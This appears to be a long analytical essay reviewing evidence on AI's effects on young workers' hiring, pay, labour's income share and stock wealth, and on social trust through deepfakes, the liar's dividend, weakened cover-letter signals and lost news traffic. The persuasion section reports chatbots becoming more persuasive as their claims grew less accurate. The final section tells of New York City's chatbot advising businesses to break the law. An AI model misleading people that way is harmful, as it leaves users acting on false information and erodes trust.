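In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms between January 2021 and June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure, an estimate of how easily a language model could automate their tasks, and split them into five groups. Software development is highly exposed, for example, and cleaning is not.

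Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three it grew by about 10 percent. The study's main figure compares the two:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 / 1.10) ≈ 0.19

Young people's employment in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. The youngest group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so most of the change doesn't show up in total employment. Across all ages, jobs in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample.

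As in the Burning Glass report, the change came through hiring. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed occupations, but young people already in those occupations didn't leave or lose their jobs more often than others.

The researchers also used Anthropic data that sort conversations with its chatbot, Claude, by whether the AI does the work or helps a person do it. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people use Claude to do the work. Where people use it for help, employment was flat or rising, and workers over 40 did slightly better than elsewhere. One possible reason is that AI is a good substitute for what people learn from textbooks, but not for what they learn on the job.

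Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations and adjusting for other differences between them.

| Adjustment | How far young people's employment growth in the most exposed fifth lagged the least exposed fifth |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of college graduates | 9 points |
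| All three | 8 points |

Adjusting for interest rates doesn't change the result, and it still holds without technology firms or computer occupations. Adjusting for education halves it, and after all three adjustments the margin of error includes zero. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, education is a competing explanation. But if AI replaces the knowledge people gain at college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. AI exposure and education overlap so much that the payroll data can't separate these possibilities.

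Timing is another problem, because exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already declining relative to other occupations before ChatGPT. By November 2022 they were back to roughly their 2018–2019 position. They have since fallen about 17 points below it, which a simple return to normal would not explain, and they kept falling after interest rates had peaked.

The most serious weakness is that ADP's sample has too many large firms and too many exposed jobs. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was only 2 points, and could have been zero. The payroll data gave 13 points for a similar period. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree about education, health and public administration,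 where the survey shows exposed jobs growing much faster than others. Young people who can't get work at large companies may be finding it elsewhere, although changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey also explain part of the difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

Employers give a more positive account. In spring 2026, Strada Institute for the Future of Work's *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era* surveyed nearly 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders. Among employers that had at least explored using AI, 46 percent said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13 percent said they had reduced it, according to Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). These percentages count employers rather than jobs, so a bank that cuts 2,000 trainee posts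 counts the same as a small firm that hires one extra assistant. Executives also have reason to give a flattering picture, so the payroll records are better evidence where the two conflict.

### What happened at firms that adopted AI

Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether anyone uses it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) measured use directly by working with Denmark's statistics office to survey people in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. In total, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered their late-2024 survey, and they matched the answers to official records of earnings and hours.

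They then compared how pay changed after chatbots arrived for people who used them and for similar people who didn't. Pay changed by about the same percentage in both groups, and the estimates rule out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 2 percent by the end of 2024. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported large productivity gains.

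Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States. But Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use didn't hire fewer young people than those that did not. If AI caused the decline, the firms that adopted it should have made the largest cuts. This is the best evidence against the view that AI caused the American decline.

The Danish evidence isn't decisive. The records stop two years after ChatGPT's release, when AI systems could do far less than they can now, while the American gap kept widening until at least mid-2026. A firm that hasn't adopted AI might also stop hiring trainees because it expects to use AI later, or because a rival that already uses it has taken its customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point to these problems with comparing adopters to other firms, and they have some geographical evidence on the other side. Employment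 of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 percent in the American states that use Claude most, and fell least in the states that use it least. High-use states may differ in other ways, such as the kinds of companies they attract.

The Danish survey also gives early evidence on new tasks, which Acemoglu and Restrepo see as the main way workers recover from automation. About 8 percent of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output, and the figure was 17 percent where employers promoted its use. Most users, 85 percent, spent the time they saved on other work. So some workers seem to be moving into new tasks, but those tasks haven't yet raised their pay.

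### Whether beginners are catching up

Humlum and Vestergaard cite two experiments, one by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond and one by Noy and Zhang, in which chatbots made people considerably more productive, especially those with less expertise.

These gains haven't yet led to higher pay. Danish workers who said chatbots saved them time earned no more than comparable non-users. In the American payroll data, trends in base pay differ little by age or exposure. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed occupations, but this was true of both older and younger workers. Base pay excludes bonuses, commissions and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so these figures could miss a widening pay gap at the top.

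Two explanations for the lack of movement in pay fit the evidence. AI may be taking over both routine and expert tasks, so the upward and downward effects on pay that Autor and Thompson describe cancel out. Or employers may be slow to change salaries, in which case the effects will come later.

One finding from Denmark is hopeful for people with little training. Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, especially to move into IT support and clerical work, where formal credentials matter less. Those who switched tended to move into better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. Some of this would probably have happened without chatbots, because ambitious workers may be more likely both to try one and to look for a better job. Employers can also influence access. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and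 Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found that firms' own AI programmes narrowed demographic gaps in chatbot use.

In the experiments, AI helps beginners most, while the payroll data show firms in exposed occupations hiring fewer of them. Both can be true, because the experiments include only people who are already doing the work. A trainee with AI might draft contracts almost as well as a colleague with three years' experience, but if the firm can get the same drafts from AI alone, it may not hire the trainee. Pay would then become more equal among people in the occupation, while fewer young people entered it.

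### Labour's share, profits and shares

The clearest change is the fall in labour's share of income in the United States. Workers received 52.8 percent of output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began measuring it in 1947, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. In early 2000 they received 63.9 percent. If they still received that share of the same output, their total pay would be 21 percent higher.

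Most of this decline came too early for generative AI to have caused it. Fortune (2026) gives an average of 55.6 percent for this decade, already more than 8 points below the 2000 level. But the latest fall has been fast. The share was 54.6 percent in the second quarter of 2025, so it lost 1.8 points in a year, while companies were spending heavily on AI.

That coincidence isn't much evidence of a causal link. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the underlying productivity gains mainly to a decade of automation, a pullback in hiring after firms overstaffed in the pandemic, and capital spending, as Shopifreaks reports in *Workers’ share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026). Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) emphasizes bargaining power. Employers briefly had to compete for workers during the pandemic,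 but workers' bargaining position has weakened markedly since. AI could be adding to that weakness if it makes firms less anxious to fill vacancies, but we can't tell from the labour share alone.

Between early 2015 and early 2026, after-tax corporate profits rose by 113 percent and wages and salaries by 68 percent, according to *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income* by ITIF, a technology policy think tank. ITIF doesn't regard the gap as a problem and argues that the country needs companies to retain more of their earnings for long-term investment. Workers would benefit only if that investment eventually raised their pay.

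AI's effect is easier to see in the stock market. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to simulate the United States without the data centre boom. He estimates that spending on construction and equipment has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of that spending goes to imports. Adding the accompanying rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, brings the total to about 0.6 percent and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. He sees possible signs of higher productivity from AI but calls them "debatable and not large", and leaves them out of the calculation.

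Other analysts see a larger effect. *AI capex and the 'wealth effect' from tech stocks* (Edwards, 2026) reports estimates that AI investment and stock wealth together drive a third of American growth. If the economy grows by 2 percent in a year, that third is nearly 0.7 percentage points, more than Furman credits to the whole boom so far. Furman warns that his result comes from a single model. On either estimate, share prices are an important part of how AI has affected the economy, and shareholders gain from them first.

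In *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, an undated Economic Policy Institute slide deck, Bivens estimates that AI-related companies account for 50 to 60 percent of the growth in share values since 2022. Because share ownership is so concentrated, gains on this scale have almost certainly widened the wealth gap. The estimate doesn't track who owned which shares, though, so it doesn't measure how much the gap widened.

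The wealth gap could also shrink quickly if share prices fell. Bivens calculates that a drop from 40 times earnings to a more reasonable 30 would reduce household wealth by $10 trillion. Households would then cut spending by about 2 percent of that loss, or $200 billion. The richest would lose most on paper, but other people could lose their jobs as spending fell, so a crash would be a poor way to reduce inequality.

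### Differences between countries

The evidence on jobs and pay comes from two rich countries. Humlum and Vestergaard chose Denmark partly because Danes use AI about as much as Americans do, and because Danish employers can hire and fire almost as easily as American ones. These similarities make the comparison with the United States useful. But both countries have high wages and many office workers, so the studies can't test the concern that AI will leave poor countries behind.

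Spending on computing capacity gives some idea of how unevenly ownership of AI is spread across countries. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms made $380 billion in capital investments in 2025, and that forecasters expected roughly twice as much in 2026. Not all of this money buys AI computers, but few other countries have companies that could spend on this scale. Any profits will go mainly to those firms' shareholders.

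Some of the gains still go abroad. Furman found that most of the American investment consists of imports, so foreign manufacturers receive a large part of the money. A country that makes chips or servers can therefore profit from the boom without owning any AI companies. A country that neither makes the equipment nor owns the companies would have to benefit by using AI well. Jeffrey Ding's work on differences in adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, is relevant to such countries.

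A country that adopts AI quickly could pull ahead of its neighbours while some of its own people, such as young workers, fall behind. An essay in the IMF's magazine (2026) describes a "two-speed expansion" in the United States, with AI-intensive sectors growing much faster than the rest. Young people also lost the most ground in the American states that use Claude most, which suggests a similar divide.

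### How severe economists expect the harm to be

Of the four gaps, only the one between labour and capital has measurably widened in these figures. It grew by 1.8 points of output in the latest year, and AI's part in that is unknown. The wealth gap has probably widened too. The wage gap shows no clear sign of widening yet, and the studies of jobs and pay do not cover poor countries.

Forecasts of AI's economic effects vary greatly. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Acemoglu, by contrast, estimated that AI would add well under 1 percent to productivity over a decade. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) compares models of which occupations and sectors are vulnerable and finds that their forecasts also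 differ widely.

In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect the damage to fall mainly on low-paid workers. They estimate that about 11 million Americans (range 6 to 16 million) may have to leave shrinking occupations over the next decade. More than 70 percent of the declining employment could be in the lowest-paid two-fifths of the labour market, in fields such as office support, retail and transport, while about 60 percent of the growing employment could be in the highest-paid two-fifths. Only one worker in seven could move to a growing occupation with little or no retraining, partly because most growing jobs require a credential.

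This is a consultancy's scenario, not a measurement, and it covers other automation and broader economic trends as well as AI. But it describes a more worrying form of inequality than the one in the recent data. A 50-year-old office clerk who needs a nursing qualification to earn the same wage has fewer options than a graduate who can't get a job at a bank.

Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary who leads RAISE US, told Boak that unemployment could rise enough to destabilize American democracy. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants governments to aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. His reason, quoted by Irwin and Brown, is that workers can demand better wages and conditions when they have several job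 offers. His proposal directly addresses the loss of bargaining power, and it would make sense even if AI had little to do with the falling labour share.

Narayanan and Kapoor's founding essay doesn't estimate how much inequality will rise. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan argued that no milestone in an AI laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, but that jobs will change radically and people will have to adapt. He criticized the idea, popular in Silicon Valley, that people should get rich quickly before their skills become worthless, and advised people to build skills that complement AI. But many young people would learn those skills in a first job, and firms are offering fewer entry-level jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI.

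## Social trust, false evidence and the press

Social trust is people's willingness to rely on others without checking up on them. Surveys measure trust in strangers by asking whether most people can be trusted, and they also measure trust in institutions such as courts, newspapers and governments. They rarely measure trust in evidence, but public life depends on it too, because people have to assume that most recordings and documents are what they seem to be. In their founding essay, Narayanan and Kapoor list eroded social trust alongside a polluted information ecosystem and a declining free press, without defining any of the three.

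Losing trust is different from believing something false. A person fooled by a faked video still trusts video, while a person who dismisses all video after hearing about fakes avoids being fooled but can't learn much from real footage.

Imagine a rumour that a mayor took a bribe, which a careful voter thinks has a 1 percent chance of being true. Then a video appears that seems to show it. How much the voter should change their mind depends on how much likelier such a video is if the bribe happened:

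odds after the video = odds before × P(video if bribe) / P(video if no bribe)

Suppose a video would surface in half of all real cases. When fakes are hard to make, one might surface in only 1 in 1,000 false cases. The ratio is then 500, and the voter should end up about 83 percent sure. If easy tools raise that rate to 1 in 20, the ratio drops to 10 and the voter should be only about 9 percent sure. The voter reasons correctly both times, but in the second case a guilty mayor probably stays in office even if the video is genuine.

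AI could weaken trust by making evidence easier to fabricate, by removing the effort that used to make some signals believable, and by reducing the income of organizations that check facts.

### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a guilty person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake, once people know that fakes are easy to make. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, considers this the main harm from AI-made media. He told Axios that he worries about it more than about people being duped (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026).

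The tactic of calling evidence fake is older than generative AI. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, answered reports of police violence in Catalonia by talking about "fake photos", and an American mayor called recordings of his own offensive remarks "phony, engineered tapes". In Gabon, a claim that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake (AI-fabricated footage) helped set off a failed coup. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) collects these cases and tests whether the tactic works.

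They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four inactive politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a false claim from the politician that the story was misinformation. One version of the claim appealed to uncertainty about what anyone can believe, and the other blamed political opponents and invited supporters to rally behind the politician.

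Both versions worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations, which political psychologists consider a medium-sized effect. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw a claim of misinformation. Even people from the other party became slightly less opposed to the politician.

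The tactic mostly failed against video. Schiff and colleagues tested each version twice on people who had watched video of the scandal, and only one of the four tests showed a gain. That test used the appeal to supporters and took place in November 2022, just after the midterm elections. By then, only 8 percent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22 percent in early 2021, so growing awareness may have made the excuse more believable. But partisan feeling also runs high around elections, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

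Trust in the media didn't fall either, compared with people who saw no response. It was 0.12 standard deviations lower than among people who saw an apology, possibly because an apology confirms that the reporters were right. Only 23 to 33 percent of the comparison groups trusted the media, so trust had little room to fall. The experiments also tested a single false claim, while voters may hear dozens in a year.

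Another result raises doubts about how much of the liar's dividend comes from fakes. Schiff and colleagues found that claiming misinformation worked better than a plain denial by only 0.06 standard deviations, a difference that could be due to chance. Politicians may be gaining only what liars have always gained from denial. Or, as the researchers point out, plain denials may also have become more effective now that people are more skeptical.

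The finding on video is reassuring, but it is the one most likely to be out of date. The last experiment took place in November 2022, when few people had seen a convincing AI video. People may now find the claim that a video is a deepfake as plausible as the claim that a story is fake news.

Evidence from Sudan suggests that many people don't examine the footage anyway. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed comments on an X post containing a recording that investigators had found to be AI-generated. Some 37 percent of comments expressed distrust of the source, 15 percent expressed support for the person in the recording, and only about 10 percent mentioned AI. So people generally rejected the fake, but often for reasons that would also have led them to reject a genuine recording. Commenters in a civil war aren't typical of voters elsewhere, though the pattern fits the American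 finding that rallying supporters works.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps told Axios that constant vigilance is tiring, and that tired people may start assuming content is fake until someone proves otherwise. In another experiment by the same American team, fact-checking could eliminate the liar's gains.

### When effort stops being a signal

Trust can also break down when every statement is true. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that an action can reveal something hidden about a person, as long as it is easier for a good candidate than a bad one. Cover letters used to work this way. A programmer who understands a job might write a specific letter in ten minutes, while one who doesn't would need an hour and so sends a standard letter. Once a chatbot can write the specific letter for both of them in seconds, the employer can no longer use it to tell them apart.

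In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers send a price and a written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score proposals on nine questions, such as whether the writer had read the job post and avoided boilerplate.

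Before ChatGPT, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs worth $30 to $250. Tailoring was a useful signal because it reflected effort, which predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job. After language models spread, tailoring stopped predicting successful completion, and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply. The average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63.

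To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market as it worked before ChatGPT and simulated it without informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Average wages fall by 5 percent. Able freelancers lose out because they tend to charge more and employers can compare little except price. The other information in a freelancer's profile explains only about 3 percent of the differences in ability.

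These effects are simulated and assume that proposals become completely uninformative. Even so, the total economic loss is only about 1 percent. Employers end up slightly better off because lower wages make up for weaker hires, while workers lose about 4 percent of what they gain from the market. The main harm is to able workers who can no longer demonstrate their ability.

Employers' actual response looks milder. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) examined 5.8 million bids on the same site from 2023, the year the site introduced a tool that writes a tailored letter at a click. The correlation between tailored letters and employer callbacks fell by 52 percent. Employers relied more on work histories, and the correlation between callbacks and freelancers' reputation scores rose by 22 percent. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion,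 but they call this result preliminary and say it may miss long-term effects.

Letters that freelancers wrote without the tool also became a weaker signal. Employers couldn't tell who had used it, so freelancers who still wrote their own letters lost credit for the work. The decline was steeper among experienced employers, who were probably quicker to notice that the letters had changed. Although nobody lied in this case, the effect is similar to the loss of trust in genuine videos once fakes are common.

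A reputation score is a decent substitute for a cover letter, but only for workers who already have a reputation. Beginners on Freelancer.com have no work history to show, and American firms in AI-exposed occupations are already hiring beginners less often.

Recruiters may reward human effort again if they can identify it. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that recruiters who learn about AI use place more value on high-quality letters written by people. It also found that AI improved weaker applicants' letters most but didn't win them more interviews, because it mostly improved standard passages that matter less to recruiters.

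Freelance coding is a small part of society, and its customers leave star ratings. A member of parliament who receives 5,000 thoughtful letters about a bill has no similar guide. The letters might come from 5,000 worried people or from one person with a chatbot, and the easiest response is to ignore them all. Nobody has measured such losses as carefully as the loss on Freelancer.com. Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss signalling in the founding essay, but it is some of the best support for their claim about trust, because the harm clearly depends on AI.

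### Less money for checking

If people can't tell whether a video or a letter is real, they need someone to check it for them. Newspapers have traditionally done much of this checking and paid for it with advertising and subscriptions, both of which depend on readers visiting their websites. Readers don't need to visit if an AI system answers their questions directly.

The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, people clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits, compared with 15 percent when there was none. They clicked a source inside the summary in 1 percent of visits. The comparison may overstate the effect, since Google tends to show summaries for simple questions that people would often have settled without clicking. But the analytics firm Chartbeat found that Google searches sent about a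 third fewer readers to news sites worldwide in late 2025 than a year earlier.

Licensing could replace some of the lost income. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024 that was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Most publishers can't negotiate deals that large. If twenty outlets report the same court ruling, an AI company needs only one of them, so each has little to gain by holding out. Copyright gives them limited help because it protects wording, not facts. In 2025 Google used the same crawler for ordinary search and AI summaries, so a publisher that blocked it would also disappear from search results.

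In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor propose requiring publishers and AI companies to negotiate under a regulator's supervision. They present this partly as a way to speed up AI adoption, because publishers who feel cheated keep their work out of AI products.

The amount of text to check is growing while the money for reporting shrinks. Graphite, a search marketing firm, ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language web articles in 2025 and estimated that about half of new articles were machine-written, up from almost none before ChatGPT. The share then levelled off. Detectors make mistakes, so the estimate is imprecise. Few people read most of this material, and Graphite found that about 86 percent of the articles that rank in Google's results were still human-written. The growth in machine-written text is therefore a much bigger problem for anyone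 who collects text in bulk than for ordinary readers.

A little fabricated material does get into the news. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, quotes Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations, as saying that legitimate outlets published some of the stories. The operatives were using those outlets' credibility to make the stories more believable. Editors who learn about such cases may also become warier of unknown freelancers, including real ones.

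### What 78 deepfakes showed

Narayanan and Kapoor have long argued against alarm over AI and elections. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. For each, they asked whether the makers meant to deceive anyone and what similar content would have cost without AI.

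In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis had openly used a clone of his own voice, and Venezuelan journalists had used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. In the other 39, they estimated that a video editor, voice actor or Photoshop expert could have made something similar for no more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

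The News Literacy Project, an American non-profit, found that "cheap fakes" (crude edits such as slowed-down speech or misleading cuts) appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the 2024 American election. In Bangladesh, they were more than twenty times as common as AI-generated content.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is because people look for information that fits what they already believe and are less critical of it. A badly edited clip is enough for a partisan who wants to believe that a candidate is senile, and the candidate's supporters won't accept even a perfect one. The main difficulty for propagandists is getting people's attention, and AI doesn't make that easier.

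They acknowledge some of their count's limits. Databases like WIRED's may miss cases, and the demand argument applies best to polarized countries with close races, where both sides already supply as much misinformation as their supporters want. A few hundred dollars, which a political party can easily spend, is a lot for a teenager who wants to make fifty clips. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a street magician spent 20 minutes and $1 making the fake phone call that imitated President Biden before the 2024 New Hampshire primary.

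In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) studied what circulated online instead of what journalists had noticed. They ran a detector over 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit and classified 5.9 percent of election-related images as deepfakes. AI images were therefore common, but most were harmless or had nothing to do with politics, and the harmful ones drew only 0.1 percent of all views on X. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that making a fake is much easier than getting people to look at it.

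In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* listed election manipulation among the widely predicted risks that had "not materialized". Its evidence was a link to the earlier analysis of 78 deepfakes, so the claim rests mainly on the 2024 elections.

### How the same people can worry about trust

AI can erode trust without having distorted elections, because these are different harms. In their deepfake study, Narayanan and Kapoor examine whether AI makes more people believe false things. They explicitly set aside the liar's dividend there, and name it as one of the "real dangers" of synthetic media. People could stop believing genuine recordings even if nobody fell for deepfakes.

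Alarm about deepfakes may itself lead people to distrust real evidence. If officials and journalists keep telling voters that fakes are everywhere, a politician caught on tape can more easily claim that the recording is fake. Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism about deepfakes could therefore protect trust in evidence, although they don't make this argument in the study.

Proponents apply a stricter test to AI misinformation than to the liar's dividend. They dismiss AI's role in misinformation because people could make the same fakes cheaply without it, but the liar's dividend also does poorly on that test. Politicians were already claiming "fake news" before deepfakes were common, the tactic worked best against written stories, and a plain denial did nearly as well. If polarization explains why people believe false claims, it probably also explains much of why they reject true ones. The proponents'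 account of demand for misinformation also suggests that loyal supporters will excuse a politician whatever the technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about trust is consistent with their scepticism, but the case is stronger for lost signals of effort and lost newspaper readers than for deepfakes. A tailored letter took effort to write before language models and now takes almost none. Newspapers, as Narayanan and Kapoor stress, were already losing money because readers and advertisers had moved to social media and other websites over two decades. AI summaries add to that decline, which is what the two mean when they call AI an amplifier.

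### The 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 tested the claim about manipulation with much better tools and far more money. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The multiple is so large partly because campaigns spent at most about $62,000 in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups made 90 percent of the ads.

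Totals for AI political ads are uncertain. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) lists at least 164 such ads identified by early September, backed by just under $80 million. The researchers found the ads through news reports, disclaimers and visible signs of AI, and they warn that they are undercounting. Their method will tend to miss the most realistic ads, which are also the most likely to deceive. The total also includes ads that AI only enhanced.

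Most of the money went to the losing side. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and James Talarico, one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most, won a Senate seat in Texas. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) concludes that the ads did not change voters' minds. Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

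An election result is weak evidence of how well advertising worked, though. Without the ads, the Republicans might have lost by more or by less. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, describe a meeting of researchers just before the vote and say that fundamental questions about AI's reliability and effectiveness remain open. Ads that voters recognize as fake may still influence them. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios that seeing a politician do something bad can leave viewers with negative feelings even when they know it never happened. Daniel Schiff, one of the researchers behind the liar's dividend experiments, similarly told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility in 2024.

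The rumours that did spread needed little AI. Open Measures monitored social media around the election, and its report *After the Vote* found thousands of accounts sharing reports of power cuts and faulty voting machines and speculating that the problems were deliberate. The rumours lost much of their force after President Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. When he later cast doubt on the voting machines, his posts got little traction beyond committed activists. In this case, what a political leader said mattered far more than what anyone could fabricate, as the demand argument predicts.

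The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. According to Ahmed, who worked on the study, the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even ones they had made themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a clip is real may therefore get a confident wrong answer and come to distrust both the clip and the chatbot.

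The midterms strengthen Narayanan and Kapoor's case that AI fakes don't decide elections. They provide much less evidence about the liar's dividend, because measuring it would require counting how often candidates dismissed genuine evidence as fake without consequence.

### Chatbots that change people's minds

Deepfake studies leave out the influence of conversation. In 2025, two large sets of experiments found that chatbots can shift political opinions, including those of people who start out opposed.

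In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and instructing it in how to argue increased it by as much as 27 percent. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

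In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for a candidate. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

These results are in tension with one part of the demand argument, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that it is extremely hard to convince people of false information that goes against their side, with or without AI. A chatbot that makes many factual claims in a conversation seems able to shift opponents somewhat, even when some of the claims are wrong. But the experimenters paid people to take part, and few voters would choose to spend ten minutes arguing with the other side's chatbot, so the main difficulty is still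 getting people's attention. That would be easier for a company whose chatbot people already consult every day.

The same ability can also reduce false beliefs. In an American experiment that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in 2024, conversations with a chatbot reduced participants' belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Social trust depends most on whether people can tell an honest persuader from a dishonest one. If the most convincing chatbots are also the least accurate, a convincing argument becomes a weaker sign that someone knows what they are talking about.

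### Whether trust is falling

Americans trust each other and their institutions much less than they did fifty years ago, but most of the decline came before generative AI. In 1972, 46 percent told the General Social Survey that most people can be trusted. The share had fallen to 34 percent by 2018, and Pew found the same figure in 2023 and 2024. Trust in the mass media has fallen furthest. In 1976, 72 percent of Americans told Gallup they trusted it a great deal or a fair amount. The Reuters Institute at Oxford, which surveys news audiences in dozens of countries, found a smaller recent drop.

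| Survey | Before ChatGPT | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Most people can be trusted (US, General Social Survey and Pew) | 34% (2018) | 34% (2023–24) |
| Trust in mass media (US, Gallup) | 34% (2022) | 28% (2025) |
| Average confidence in major institutions (US, Gallup) | 27% (2022) | 28% (2025) |
| Trust in most news most of the time (many countries, Reuters Institute) | 42% (2022) | 40% (2025) |

Trust in the American media is the only measure here that has clearly fallen since ChatGPT appeared, by 6 points in three years. It had already fallen 11 points in the previous four years, from 45 percent in 2018, so the decline didn't speed up. In 2025 about half of Democrats trusted the media, compared with only 8 percent of Republicans. AI doesn't readily explain that gap, since both groups live with the same technology.

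None of this decline can be confidently traced to AI, though AI may still have had an effect. The surveys measure trust in people and institutions, while the best-documented harm is to trust in particular kinds of evidence, such as letters and recordings. An employer can stop believing cover letters and still tell a pollster that most people can be trusted. The figures also stop in 2025, before the surge in AI political advertising.

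### New York City's chatbot

Institutions can lose trust through their own use of AI, even without deception. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a chatbot that New York City launched in 2023 to answer business owners' questions. In 2024 reporters at The Markup, a news site, found that it gave businesses advice that would lead them to break the law, including that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Narayanan and Kapoor blame inadequate testing and say that governments that move too quickly lose trust and legitimacy.

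The mistake was worse coming from a city government than from a private chatbot, because people reasonably expect a city to know its own laws. The city could have fined a shopkeeper for following its own advice. But Narayanan and Kapoor do not measure any loss of trust, and a single embarrassing tool may have had little effect on what New Yorkers think of their city.

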